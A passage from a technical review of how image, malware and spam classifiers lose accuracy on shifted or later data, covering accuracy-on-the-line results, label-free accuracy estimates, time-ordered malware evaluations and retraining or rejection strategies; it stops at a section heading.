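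Chance cannot explain the drops, because with 10,000 images it moves a score by about one point at most. Overuse of the old test set is a more plausible cause, but it should have left the newest models, which came after the most tuning, with little gain on the new images. Instead, each additional point on the old test set went with about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues concede that overuse might still have added the same amount to every model's drop.

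That leaves small differences between the old and new images. To test their effect, Recht and colleagues built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, all correctly labelled, and varied only how often workers had selected the images. With an average selection rate of 73%, accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average. At 85% it fell by 3.2 points, and at 93% it rose by 2.1. This detail of data cleaning moved the scores by 14 points, about the gap between the best network in the study and most of the weakest ones. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) fits this account. It scores each image by how confusing it is to a model, and traces much of the accuracy drop on shifted datasets to a larger share of confusing images. People do not seem to find the new images harder, since in a small trial they did about as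 well on the new CIFAR-10 images as on the old ones.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues asked whether the same regularity appears under larger changes. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour rules to large neural networks. They tested each model on held-out examples from the source of its training data and on examples from a changed source, then plotted the two accuracies against each other, with one dot per model.

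Both axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ by $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, the same bell-curve function that appears in the formula for certified radii. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where a gain from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors. A straight line on ordinary axes goes wrong there. The one that Recht and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10,

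$$\text{new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7,$$

predicts 93.6% for the best model, which really scored 95.5%, and only 96.3% for a model that made no errors on the old test set.

Recht and colleagues list the old and new CIFAR-10 scores of seven models, and on the probit scale each model loses between 0.42 and 0.47. A model that scored 95% on the old test set has a probit score of $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)=1.64$. Subtracting 0.45 gives 1.19, which converts back to a predicted new accuracy of 88%. A model that scored 99% should get about 97%.

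Recht and colleagues suggest how such a pattern could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty, drawn from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a model with skill $s$ classifies an image of difficulty $\tau$ correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. Its accuracy over the whole test set is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right).$$

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied in difficulty, $\mu$ rises and $\sigma$ stays the same, so every model's accuracy falls by the same amount on the probit scale. They offer this only as an illustration.

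Miller and colleagues used $R^2$ to measure how closely the dots follow a line. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line accounts for, and it is 1 if all the dots lie on the line.

| Training data | Changed test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same categories, images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Old test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
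| ImageNet | Rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

The last figure does not show a precise line, and Miller and colleagues note that many of the animal species have too few test photographs for a good estimate. The pattern is strikingly regular elsewhere. On CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, training for longer, training on more examples from the same source or changing the training settings moved a model along the line but not off it. The domain-adaptation bounds give no reason to expect this, because they only limit how far new accuracy can be from old accuracy, and the points could fall anywhere within that limit.

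Miller and colleagues prove that a line must appear in one simple case. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the input be $y\mu$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ features, where $\mu$ is now a vector. The shift replaces $\mu$ by $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$ and $\sigma$ by $\gamma\sigma$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta\cdot x$. Its accuracies before and after the shift satisfy

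$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

The first term is a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, the same for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers and could scatter the dots, but a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any weights chosen without knowledge of it. With 95% probability, the fraction $\theta\cdot\Delta/\|\theta\|$ is at most $\sqrt{7.4/d}$, which is below 0.01 for 100,000 features.

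### Ranking and level

If the line slopes upwards, the model with the higher held-out accuracy will also be more accurate on the new data, so choosing between models doesn't require knowing the slope or offset. Miller and colleagues cite the line as a reason to select models by held-out accuracy when one expects a shift of this kind. Predicting how accurate the chosen model will be requires both the slope and the offset. Researchers obtained them from labelled examples of the new data, but an operator who had such examples could test the classifier on them directly. An operator also can't borrow the numbers from another dataset. The ImageNet models whose scores Recht and colleagues print lost between 0.31 and 0.36 on the probit scale, compared with 0.45 in the other experiment, although the two experiments changed the data in nearly the same way.

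Even the ranking is less reliable than an $R^2$ of 0.99 suggests. The ImageNet models range from 21% to 83% accuracy, and a line through such a wide spread can fit closely without determining the order of models with similar accuracy. The models that ranked first and fourth on the old ImageNet test set, with 82.9% and 82.5%, both scored 72.2% on the new one. Operators usually choose among good models with similar scores. Miller and colleagues conjecture that on several of these datasets the line predicts new accuracy to within one percentage point. That is excellent for a photograph classifier at 70%, but a spam filter with a predicted accuracy of 99% could make anywhere from no errors to twice as many as expected.

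### Equal scores, unequal results

Miller and colleagues also report shifts with no such line. One example is Camelyon17, where a classifier decides whether a small image of lymph-node tissue contains a breast-cancer tumour. The training and held-out images come from the same three hospitals, and the changed test set comes from another. Among models with 95% held-out accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Strong data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, reduced it but did not eliminate it.

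Many different classifiers can do equally well on the training data and the held-out test, and accidents such as random starting values can decide which one training produces. Researchers call this problem underspecification. For example, hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Suppose one network recognises tumour cells by their shape and another by the tint of the stain, and both features work equally well at the three hospitals that supplied the training and held-out images. The held-out test can't separate the two networks, but the second may fail completely at a hospital with a different stain. Miller and colleagues cite *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) among earlier studies in which models with similar held-out scores performed differently on changed data.

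The test set itself may also weaken the link between old and new accuracy. The held-out portion of Camelyon17 contains 33,560 images, but they come from only 30 slides, all of which also supplied training images. When Miller and colleagues imitated this on CIFAR-10 by filling the test set with altered copies of a few images, new accuracy became harder to predict from old accuracy. The effect was much weaker when they did the same to the training set. Random splits of malware data may have a similar problem, because variants of the same malware appear in both the training and test sets.

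The linear link between old and new accuracy can also fail under a change that looks trivial. When Miller and colleagues added plain random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, $R^2$ fell to 0.44. With noise that had the same pattern of variation as the photographs, it was 0.93. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, but plain noise makes them differ at random. It therefore does most harm to classifiers that rely on fine differences between neighbouring pixels, and held-out accuracy doesn't show which classifiers those are.

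### How mistaken labels can reverse the relation

In these cases a higher held-out score is a poor guide to accuracy on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that it can even accompany lower accuracy on new data. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour partly predicted the label, replaced some of the labels with wrong ones, and trained networks until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. They then tested them on correctly labelled digits with a weaker link between colour and label. Networks with higher held-out accuracy did better on these changed digits when few training labels were wrong, but worse when many were.

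The same thing happened in more than 400 networks trained on satellite images. The region of the world partly predicted the label, and Sanyal and colleagues had corrupted labels with probability one half. Without the corruption, the relation was positive. With it, the relation was still positive, though weaker, when they kept the networks from memorising the corrupted labels, for example by stopping training early.

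They prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Some features carry the true signal, and the rest are nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the correct label. The shift changes only the nuisance features. A classifier that ignored them would be unaffected, but one that has memorised wrong labels has had to use them, because the signal features point to the correct label. Suppose the classifier gives weight to $n$ nuisance features, each weight has a size between $\tau$ and $M$, and the shift pushes against these weights by $\gamma$ on average, with random variation $\sigma$ in each feature. If no input has a score above $C$, and $C$ is at most $n\tau\gamma$, then an input that the classifier had labelled positive changes to negative with probability at least

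$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\,(\tau\gamma-C/n)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right).$$

For example, suppose every nuisance weight has size 0.1, with $\gamma=0.5$, $\sigma=1$ and $C=10$. With 200 nuisance features, the average push equals the highest score, so the theorem gives no guarantee. With 250 features, at least 71% of such inputs flip, and with 400, practically all of them do.

Collecting more data of the same quality can make this worse. At a fixed rate of mistakes, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise, so the classifier uses more nuisance features. In simulations with linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues found that held-out accuracy kept rising with the amount of data while accuracy after the shift fell. Corrupting half of all labels is extreme, and the experiments do not establish how often ordinary datasets behave this way. But wrong labels are common wherever users supply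 them by clicking "report spam", and a network trained to fit every example will fit the wrong labels too.

### Averages that hide a reversal

Held-out accuracy can be positively related to accuracy on a new test set as a whole but negatively related to accuracy on part of it. Suppose models A and B have held-out accuracies of 80% and 90%, and a quarter of the new photographs are infrared. A scores 80% on the ordinary photographs and 60% on the infrared ones, while B scores 92% and 40%. B's overall accuracy is higher, at 79% to A's 75%, so an analyst who looks only at the totals will conclude that held-out accuracy was a good guide.

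Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard datasets for groups of test examples on which models with higher held-out accuracy did worse. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset, used an algorithm to select the examples, and checked the selection on models not used to make it. On 71,433 chest X-rays from a hospital system absent from the training data, the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on these X-rays was 0.86 overall and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. On CivilComments, which contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, the correlation was negative on a subset of 25,000 out of 52,823. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings and sketches, the largest subset with a negative correlation was only 6% of the images.

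An algorithm that searches tens of thousands of examples for subsets where higher old accuracy goes with lower new accuracy will tend to find some, so these subsets do not represent typical new data. Random subsets of the same size showed the usual positive relation. Still, the reversal also appeared in models not used in the search, including models of a different design, which would be unlikely if the selection had produced it by chance. The reversal matters more for a toxicity filter than for a wildlife camera, because people who want to post abuse can stick to the kinds of comment that get through.

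*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives the conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on shortcuts, and shows that the linear relationship between old and new accuracy disappears under those conditions. Since most leading datasets still show the relationship, the paper concludes that they do not contain such shifts. On this view, held-out accuracy has a good record partly because of which changes researchers happened to collect, and the relationship is weaker evidence than many researchers had thought that shortcuts do little harm in practice.

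Most current classifiers start from a network already trained on a very large dataset, which makes all these results harder to apply. Such pretraining can raise a model's accuracy on new data above the line that links old and new accuracy. Miller and colleagues found this for wildlife cameras and for CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. On satellite images, they found that pretrained models scored higher but stayed on the same line. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP-type models on their difficult subsets, the correlations were strongly positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against reading this as robustness, because the models had trained on neither dataset, or possibly on both. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, point out more generally that web-scale training data cover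 so many kinds of image that a supposedly new test set may not be new to the model.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

An operator usually has plenty of new inputs but no labels for them. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose an estimate that needs only the classifier's confidence, for example the probability it assigns to its preferred answer. The method is average thresholded confidence:

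1. Run the classifier on labelled held-out examples and count its errors.
2. Find the confidence threshold below which the same number of held-out examples fall.
3. Run the classifier on the new, unlabelled inputs. The share that falls below the threshold is the estimated error rate.

Suppose a filter makes 300 errors on 10,000 held-out messages, and 300 of those messages have a confidence below 0.81. If 1,100 of 10,000 new messages fall below 0.81, the method estimates 1,100 errors, or 89% accuracy. The method uses only the totals, so the low-confidence messages need not be the ones the filter got wrong. It assumes that the number of low-confidence messages will still equal the number of errors on the new data. In tests on images and text, under artificial corruptions, rebuilt test sets and new subgroups, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

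The assumption can't hold for every shift. Garg and colleagues prove that learning from unlabelled inputs, or estimating accuracy from them, always requires some assumption about what changed. Suppose a filter flags every message with a link. In the old mail, half the messages were spam, and 90% of spam and 30% of legitimate mail contained links, so the filter's error rate was 20%. In the new mail, 84% of messages contain links. Two different shifts could produce this same unlabelled mail. If the cause is prior-probability shift, with spam now 90% of the mail, the error rate is 12%. If it is covariate shift, because people use more links, the error rate is 23%.

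Baek and colleagues (2022) instead use agreement between models, which can be measured without labels. They observed that when the accuracies of neural networks follow a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree follow nearly the same line. The operator trains several networks, measures how often each pair agrees on the old and on the new inputs, fits a line to these rates on the probit scale, and applies it to the held-out accuracy. Suppose pairs that agreed on 95% of the old mail agree on 88% of the new, and pairs that agreed on 90% now agree on 80%. Both rates have dropped by about 0.45 on the probit scale, so a filter with a held-out accuracy of 97% should score about 92% on the new mail. The method assumes that the two lines coincide. This assumption fails if all the networks have learned the same shortcut, because they will still agree when it makes them all wrong.

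*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten label-free methods on 29 changed datasets with 1,444 models. It tested only whether each method ranked the models correctly. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means the correct order, 0 an unrelated order and −1 the reverse order.

| Changed test data | Thresholded confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, rebuilt test set | 0.99 | 1.00 |
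| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays of one patient group | 0.05 | −0.53 |

On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, held-out accuracy already puts the models in almost the right order without any new data, so the results in the top rows are less impressive than they look. An estimate would be most useful on Camelyon17, where held-out scores do not help, but agreement ranks the models there nearly backwards. The two methods did fairly well on CivilComments, but two of the other eight had correlations below −0.75 on the same data, and nobody could have told from the unlabelled comments which methods to trust.

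Yu, Li and colleagues blame shortcuts for many of the failures. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, nearly all the blond people in the training data are women, and networks confidently label blond men as not blond. Such errors stay above the confidence threshold, so the method counts them as correct. The failures did not appear when the researchers tested subgroups of PACS that had no strong shortcut.

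How familiar new inputs look to a model is an unreliable guide to its accuracy on them. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), which covers 50 models trained on radar images, the share of inputs that looked familiar to a model correlated significantly with its accuracy on only one dataset, and that correlation was only about 0.3. High held-out accuracy also does not mean that a model is good at detecting foreign inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) finds that detection improves as held-out accuracy on ImageNet rises to about 76%, then declines slightly.

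### When someone chooses the shift

None of these experiments includes an attacker who adapts to the classifier. ImageNet-A comes closest, because its makers selected photographs that one network, a ResNet-50, had misclassified, but the photographs stay the same whichever model is tested. A single line does not fit the relationship between old and new accuracy on this set, so Miller and colleagues had to fit separate lines to models below and above the ResNet-50's accuracy.

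Robustness to attack also seems to be separate from robustness to natural change. Recht and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist small malicious alterations, and its accuracy on the rebuilt test set fell almost exactly on the line for ordinary models. Under such alterations, models of this kind do far better than ordinary models with similar or higher held-out accuracy, which is why Miller and colleagues say that adversarial shifts do not follow the line.

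Their theorem requires the direction $\Delta$ to be independent of the classifier's weights, a condition that an attacker who knows the weights can violate. With $\alpha/\gamma=0.7$, $\beta/(\gamma\sigma)=2$ and 100,000 features, a random shift lowers one classifier's accuracy from 98% on held-out data to about 92.5% and a rival's from 95% to about 87.5%, so the first stays ahead. If an attacker instead chooses the direction exactly opposed to the first classifier's weights, a shift of the same size lowers its accuracy to 29%. The rival still scores 71% under that shift if its weights point in a fairly different direction, with a cosine of 0.3 between the two.

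## Malware and spam classifiers tested on later data

Malware and spam can change within months, while photographs of frogs and trucks look much the same from year to year. Most malware and spam samples are also dated, so researchers can train a classifier on samples up to some date and test it on later ones, without having to collect new test data as image researchers did. This time-ordered split imitates the position of an operator, who can train only on past samples but has to classify new ones.

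### How a random split leaks the future

A random split of three years of apps puts apps from every month into both the training set and the test set. Suppose a new malware family appears in March 2016 and produces 100 variants. In each round of ten-fold cross-validation, the classifier trains on about 90 of them and is tested on the rest. A classifier built in 2014 could not have trained on any of them. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore consider cross-validation scores for malware detectors inflated.

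Some test apps are almost exact copies of training apps. Attackers often repackage an app, which means changing trivial details and publishing it under a new name. In *Better Call Graphs*, Hossain, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for such copies by comparing call graphs, which record the calls between a program's functions. They counted two apps as duplicates if six properties of their graphs matched exactly, including the number of functions and calls. Removing the duplicates reduced a collection of about 50,000 apps to 10,057. In a random split of the larger collection, many test apps would have had a duplicate in the training set.

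A time-ordered split still leaves copies of old apps in the test set, but only copies released after the originals, and an operator would encounter those copies too.

### The TESSERACT experiments

Pendlebury and colleagues measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. The labels came from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus programs. An app counted as malicious if at least four programs flagged it and as harmless if none did. They excluded apps flagged by one to three programs.

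They tested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. DREBIN describes an app with a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a given permission or calls a given system function, and fits a linear classifier to them. MaMaDroid estimates how often functions of one kind call functions of another and passes these frequencies to a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The table gives F1 for four ways of splitting the data, with the same share of malware in training and testing.

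| Split | DREBIN, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 10% malware | DREBIN, 90% malware | MaMaDroid, 90% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (ten-fold cross-validation) | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Testing on apps older than the training data | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

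With a realistic share of malware, DREBIN's F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's from 0.83 to 0.32 when the test apps were newer than the training apps. Most of the errors were missed malware: DREBIN missed 3,851 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 965 harmless ones. Its average monthly precision was 75%, but it caught 48% of the malware. MaMaDroid's precision was 77%, and it caught 20%.

Plain accuracy would have hidden most of this. Of the roughly 72,000 apps in the two test years, DREBIN still labelled about 93% correctly and MaMaDroid about 92%. A program that flagged no apps as malware would have reached 90%.

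The 90% columns also hide the decay, but for a different reason. As with WildJailbreak, a program that flagged everything would score well on a test set with this much malware, with an F1 of 0.95. DREBIN's 0.94 on the later apps is slightly below that, and MaMaDroid's 0.96 is barely above it. The training set also helps hide the decay, because a detector trained on 90% malware learns to flag apps readily. When Pendlebury and colleagues kept malware at 10% in training and raised its share only in the test set, the decay reappeared, and DREBIN's F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.62. MaMaDroid's developers had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 on data that was 86% malware.

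Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a fair test:

1. Every training app is older than every test app.
2. Within each test period, the harmless and malicious apps come from the same dates.
3. The share of malware in the test set matches the share in use.

Taking malware from one archive and harmless apps from another can easily break the second condition. If the malware dates from 2012 and the harmless apps from 2015, a classifier can tell them apart by looking for system functions that Android introduced in between. It then recognises an app's age rather than what the app does. The third condition requires an estimate from outside the dataset. For Android, estimates ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and the researchers chose 10%.

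A single F1 for two years doesn't show when the failures happened. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore compute the score for each month and summarise the months by the area under time, or AUT:

$$\mathrm{AUT}=\frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{s_1+s_2}{2}+\frac{s_2+s_3}{2}+\cdots+\frac{s_{N-1}+s_N}{2}\right).$$

Here $s_1$ is the score in the first period, $s_2$ the score in the second, and so on through all $N$ periods. Suppose F1 is 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6 in four successive months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.55, so the AUT is their sum, 1.95, divided by 3, or 0.65. A detector that scored 0.65 every month would have the same AUT, so an operator also needs to see the monthly scores, although these are noisy. Pendlebury and colleagues aim for at least 1,000 apps per period, which at 10% malware means about 100 malicious ones. If a detector catches half of them, chance alone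 can move its measured detection rate by ten percentage points either way.

Over the 24 months, the AUT for F1 was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that used DREBIN's features. MaMaDroid also scored lowest in cross-validation on the same apps, but the other two differed little there. DREBIN did better than the network in the first few months, so the choice between them depends on how soon the operator can retrain.

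### Android apps from 2013 to 2025

Those apps are now about ten years old. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, assembled 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 because they had too few from that year. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and tested them on three later periods. One detector was LightGBM, a widely used method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. With features similar to DREBIN's, it gave these results on a scale of 0 to 100:

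| Test apps | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 91.6 | 98.4 |
| 2016–2017 | 40.3 | 82.3 |
| 2018–2025 | 35.7 | 84.0 |

Kamol and colleagues label the 2014 test "IID", but those apps also came after the training data. The detector evidently still performed well after a one-year gap, and most of the decline in performance appeared by 2016 and 2017.

F1 fell much further than AUC partly because F1 depends on the threshold. Suppose a detector in 2013 scored malware at about 0.9 and harmless apps at about 0.1, and the operator set the threshold at 0.5. If newer malware gets a score of 0.4 and harmless apps stay at about 0.1, the detector still ranks every malicious app above every harmless one, so its AUC is perfect. But it catches none of the newer malware, so its F1 is 0.

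The share of malware also changed from year to year. It was 62% in 2020 and just over 1% in 2024 and 2025, by Kamol and colleagues' counts. A detector that always caught 60% of the malware and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless apps would have an F1 of 0.74 with the 2020 mix and 0.22 with the 2025 mix. Its AUC would be the same in both years, because AUC does not depend on how common malware is. Some of the fall in F1 is therefore due to the changing share of malware in the dataset rather than to ageing.

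The drop in AUC from 98.4 to 84.0 is still serious. Given a random malicious app and a random harmless one, the detector ranks the harmless one as more suspicious 16% of the time, up from 1.6%.

Moving the threshold can recover some of the lost F1, but with more false alarms. Pendlebury and colleagues got a similar result by removing harmless apps from MaMaDroid's training data until half of it was malware. The retrained detector missed 2,689 malicious apps in 2015 and 2016 instead of 5,689, and its AUT rose from 0.32 to 0.53, but its false alarms rose from 274 to 4,160.

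Performance in McNdroid did not decay steadily. LightGBM's AUC was slightly higher in 2018–2025 than in 2016–2017, and its F1 varied widely within each period. In 2016–2017, F1 averaged 40.3, with a standard deviation of 31.8 across years and repeated runs. If the repeated runs agreed closely, F1 was roughly 70 in one year and 10 in the other.

Changes in which malware families were common may explain this. The dowgin family supplied 6,839 apps in 2013, more than any other family. It supplied 2,259 in 2016, 32 in 2017, and 980 in 2019. The dnotua family went from two apps in 2013 to 3,547 in 2017. A detector trained on 2013 data would plausibly do badly in 2017 and partly recover when families from its training data came back.

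Kamol and colleagues also tried features from running each app and from its call graph. Combining several kinds of feature raised LightGBM's F1 for 2018–2025 from 35.7 to 47.9 but lowered its AUC to 79.1. They report the best combination for each detector and test period, which an operator can't know in advance.

### Windows programs and archived spam

Android may be an unusually difficult case. Pendlebury and colleagues extended their study to Windows programs and PDF files and found less pronounced drift in both.

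EMBER2024 is a large collection of Windows programs, with training data from 52 weeks and test data from the next 12. Its developers observed that LightGBM detectors withstood several weeks of drift. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) cites this finding in its plan for a new test on the same data. It also cites an Android detector whose F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months. EMBER2024's 12-week test period is too short to show whether a Windows detector would have lasted better over six months.

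The EMBER2024 test set is also half malware. Alharbi and Syed plan to repeat their measurements at about one malicious file to 55 harmless ones, which is closer to what companies report from their own computers. At that ratio, a detector that catches 95% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless files would have a precision of 63%, compared with 99% on the released test set.

*Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam* (Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda, 2018) trains a simple linear filter on each year's spam, using messages sent to decoy addresses from 2000 to 2016, and tests it on the other years. The accuracy of the filter trained on spam from 2000 fell rapidly after 2001 and then levelled off. The filters from 2005, 2010 and 2015 stayed accurate in all years. The strongest signs of spam also changed. In 2000 and 2001 they included "viagra", "free" and "money", while in 2015 and 2016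 they included a Japanese character encoding and "ru", probably from Russian web addresses.

The experiment is too weak to show that spam became more stable after the early 2000s, as these results might suggest. Every year's dataset used the same harmless mail, which came from the energy company Enron and dated from around 2000 and 2001. A filter could therefore do well in any year by recognising Enron's office mail, and the names "dave" and "daren" were among the strongest signs of harmless mail. The archive also contained far fewer spam messages from 2000 than from later years, so the oldest filter may have failed because it had too little training data, not because spam changed.

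### Retraining on new labels

Few operators would leave a malware detector unchanged for two years. Pendlebury and colleagues tested how much monthly updates help. In one version, they labelled every app from the past month and added it to the training data. In another, called active learning, they labelled only the apps the detector was least certain about, whose predicted probability of malware was closest to one half. The table gives the AUT for F1 over the 24 months.

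| Apps labelled each month | Total labels | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Least certain 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Least certain 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Least certain 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Labelling about 30 apps a month gave DREBIN more than half the benefit of labelling every app, and labelling more than a quarter of the apps added almost no further benefit. But even with every app labelled, DREBIN scored only 0.82, compared with 0.91 in cross-validation. This suggests that a detector's performance can drop within a month of its last update.

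One per cent was manageable in this experiment because the dataset was small. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that up to 10,000 apps a day reach the Google Play store and that an average company can examine about 80 a day by hand. One per cent of 10,000 is 100 apps a day, more than such a company can examine.

The experiment also used better labels than an operator would have had. Antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, and Pendlebury and colleagues chose apps old enough for their verdicts to have settled. An operator who retrains at the end of the month has to use early, less reliable verdicts or pay analysts for better ones.

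Kamol and colleagues tested monthly updates over a longer period, using a method that Chen and colleagues designed for such updates. With 50 new labels a month, the method's score (presumably F1) was 89.4 in 2014, 77.5 in 2016–2017 and 61.7 in 2018–2025. With 400 a month, the scores were 95.9, 87.0 and 70.5. Both versions did far better in the later years than the LightGBM detector without updates. The remaining decline is harder to interpret, because malware was so rare in the last two years of the dataset that F1 would have fallen even if the detector had stayed equally good.

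Which apps were labeled mattered at least as much as how many. CADE, another method, selects apps that differ from anything in the training data. With the same 400 labels a month, it scored 92.4, 52.2 and 20.6. In the last period, it did worse than Chen and colleagues' method did with 50 labels a month.

### Setting uncertain cases aside

A detector can also leave an app unclassified and pass it to a person. Transcend, a method from 2017, compares each new app with apps whose labels are known. If the app fits its predicted class unusually badly, the method withholds the prediction.

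Pendlebury and colleagues applied a rejection rule based on Transcend. With DREBIN, the rule set aside 10,283 apps, about one in seven, and AUT on the rest rose from 0.58 to 0.72. With MaMaDroid, it set aside 3,595, and AUT fell from 0.32 to 0.28. Rejection removes only low-confidence errors, and MaMaDroid probably labeled much of the malware it missed as harmless with high confidence. Accuracy estimates based on a model's confidence fail for the same reason when the model has learned a shortcut.

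The version of MaMaDroid trained on data that was half malware benefited more, and its AUT rose from 0.53 to 0.68. But it set aside 24,390 apps, a third of the total. Examining them at 80 a day would take ten months.

McFadden and colleagues trained their detector, DRMD, to reject apps as well as classify them. It learns by trial and error, gaining points for correct decisions and for rejecting apps it would have misclassified, and losing points for rejecting apps it would have classified correctly. They tested it on apps from 2014 to 2018 and from 2021 to 2023, training on the first year of each period.

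Even without setting aside uncertain apps or using new labels, a version of DRMD beat the best conventional detector by an average of 5.2 points of AUT (on a scale of 0 to 100) across four combinations of dataset and features. In one combination, it was 3.7 points worse. Its AUT ranged from 44 to 61, so much of the decay remained. Setting aside uncertain apps raised the 61, which came from apps dated 2021 to 2023, to 75 at the largest quota that McFadden and colleagues tried.

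An operator with several detectors can use falling agreement among them as another warning sign that requires no labels. Kamol and colleagues trained three detectors on 2013 apps, each using a different kind of feature, and measured their agreement with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It fell from 0.77 in 2014 to below zero by 2024. Such a fall shows that something has changed, but it doesn't show which detector is right.

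### Language-model agents and prior knowledge

Large language models might lose accuracy more slowly, because they can reason about what an app is designed to do and don't have to rely on which system functions were common in last year's malware. Zeng, Xian and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Moirae* with a team of language-model agents. Their system runs each app for two minutes on a simulated phone. One agent examines the screenshots, another the sequence of screens and buttons, and a third the system functions that the app called. A fourth reads their findings and classifies the app.

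Zeng and colleagues compared Moirae with conventional detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016. One was Chen and colleagues' continuous-learning method, which apparently did not get the monthly labels it was designed to use. That method's accuracy fell from 92.5% on apps from 2017 to 61.5% on apps from 2021, while Moirae's stayed between about 87% and 92% over the same period.

The comparison somewhat favours Moirae. Over the five years combined, Moirae had higher accuracy than the continuous-learning method (89.2% against 84.9%) but a lower F1 (79.6 against 85.1). Moirae's published precision, detection rate and accuracy are consistent with each other only if about 25% of its test apps were malicious, compared with about 50% for the other detectors. On a test set that was half malicious, Moirae's error rates would give it an accuracy of about 87% and an F1 of about 87, roughly two points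 ahead of the continuous-learning method on each measure.

The difference in class mix can't explain the result for 2021. Moirae detected about 77% of the malware that year. If a quarter of the apps were malicious, its accuracy on an even mix would have been about 86%, far above 61.5%.

A more serious problem is that the training text of Moirae's language models may have described the malware in the test. The conventional detectors were trained only on data from 2016 or earlier, whereas Moirae used language models from 2026. Their training text probably included years of security reports about the malware of 2017 to 2021, and may have named individual apps in the test. If so, the experiment breaks the rule that training data must be older than test data, and Zeng and colleagues did not check for this. A fair test would use only apps that appeared after the models' training data ended. If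 a model did equally well on apps from just before and just after that date, its success would be unlikely to come from information about the test apps in its training text.

Moirae also needs a lot of computation. It typically processed between 100,000 and a million tokens, or word fragments, per app, so 10,000 apps a day would require one to ten billion tokens.

### Noisy labels and mixed causes

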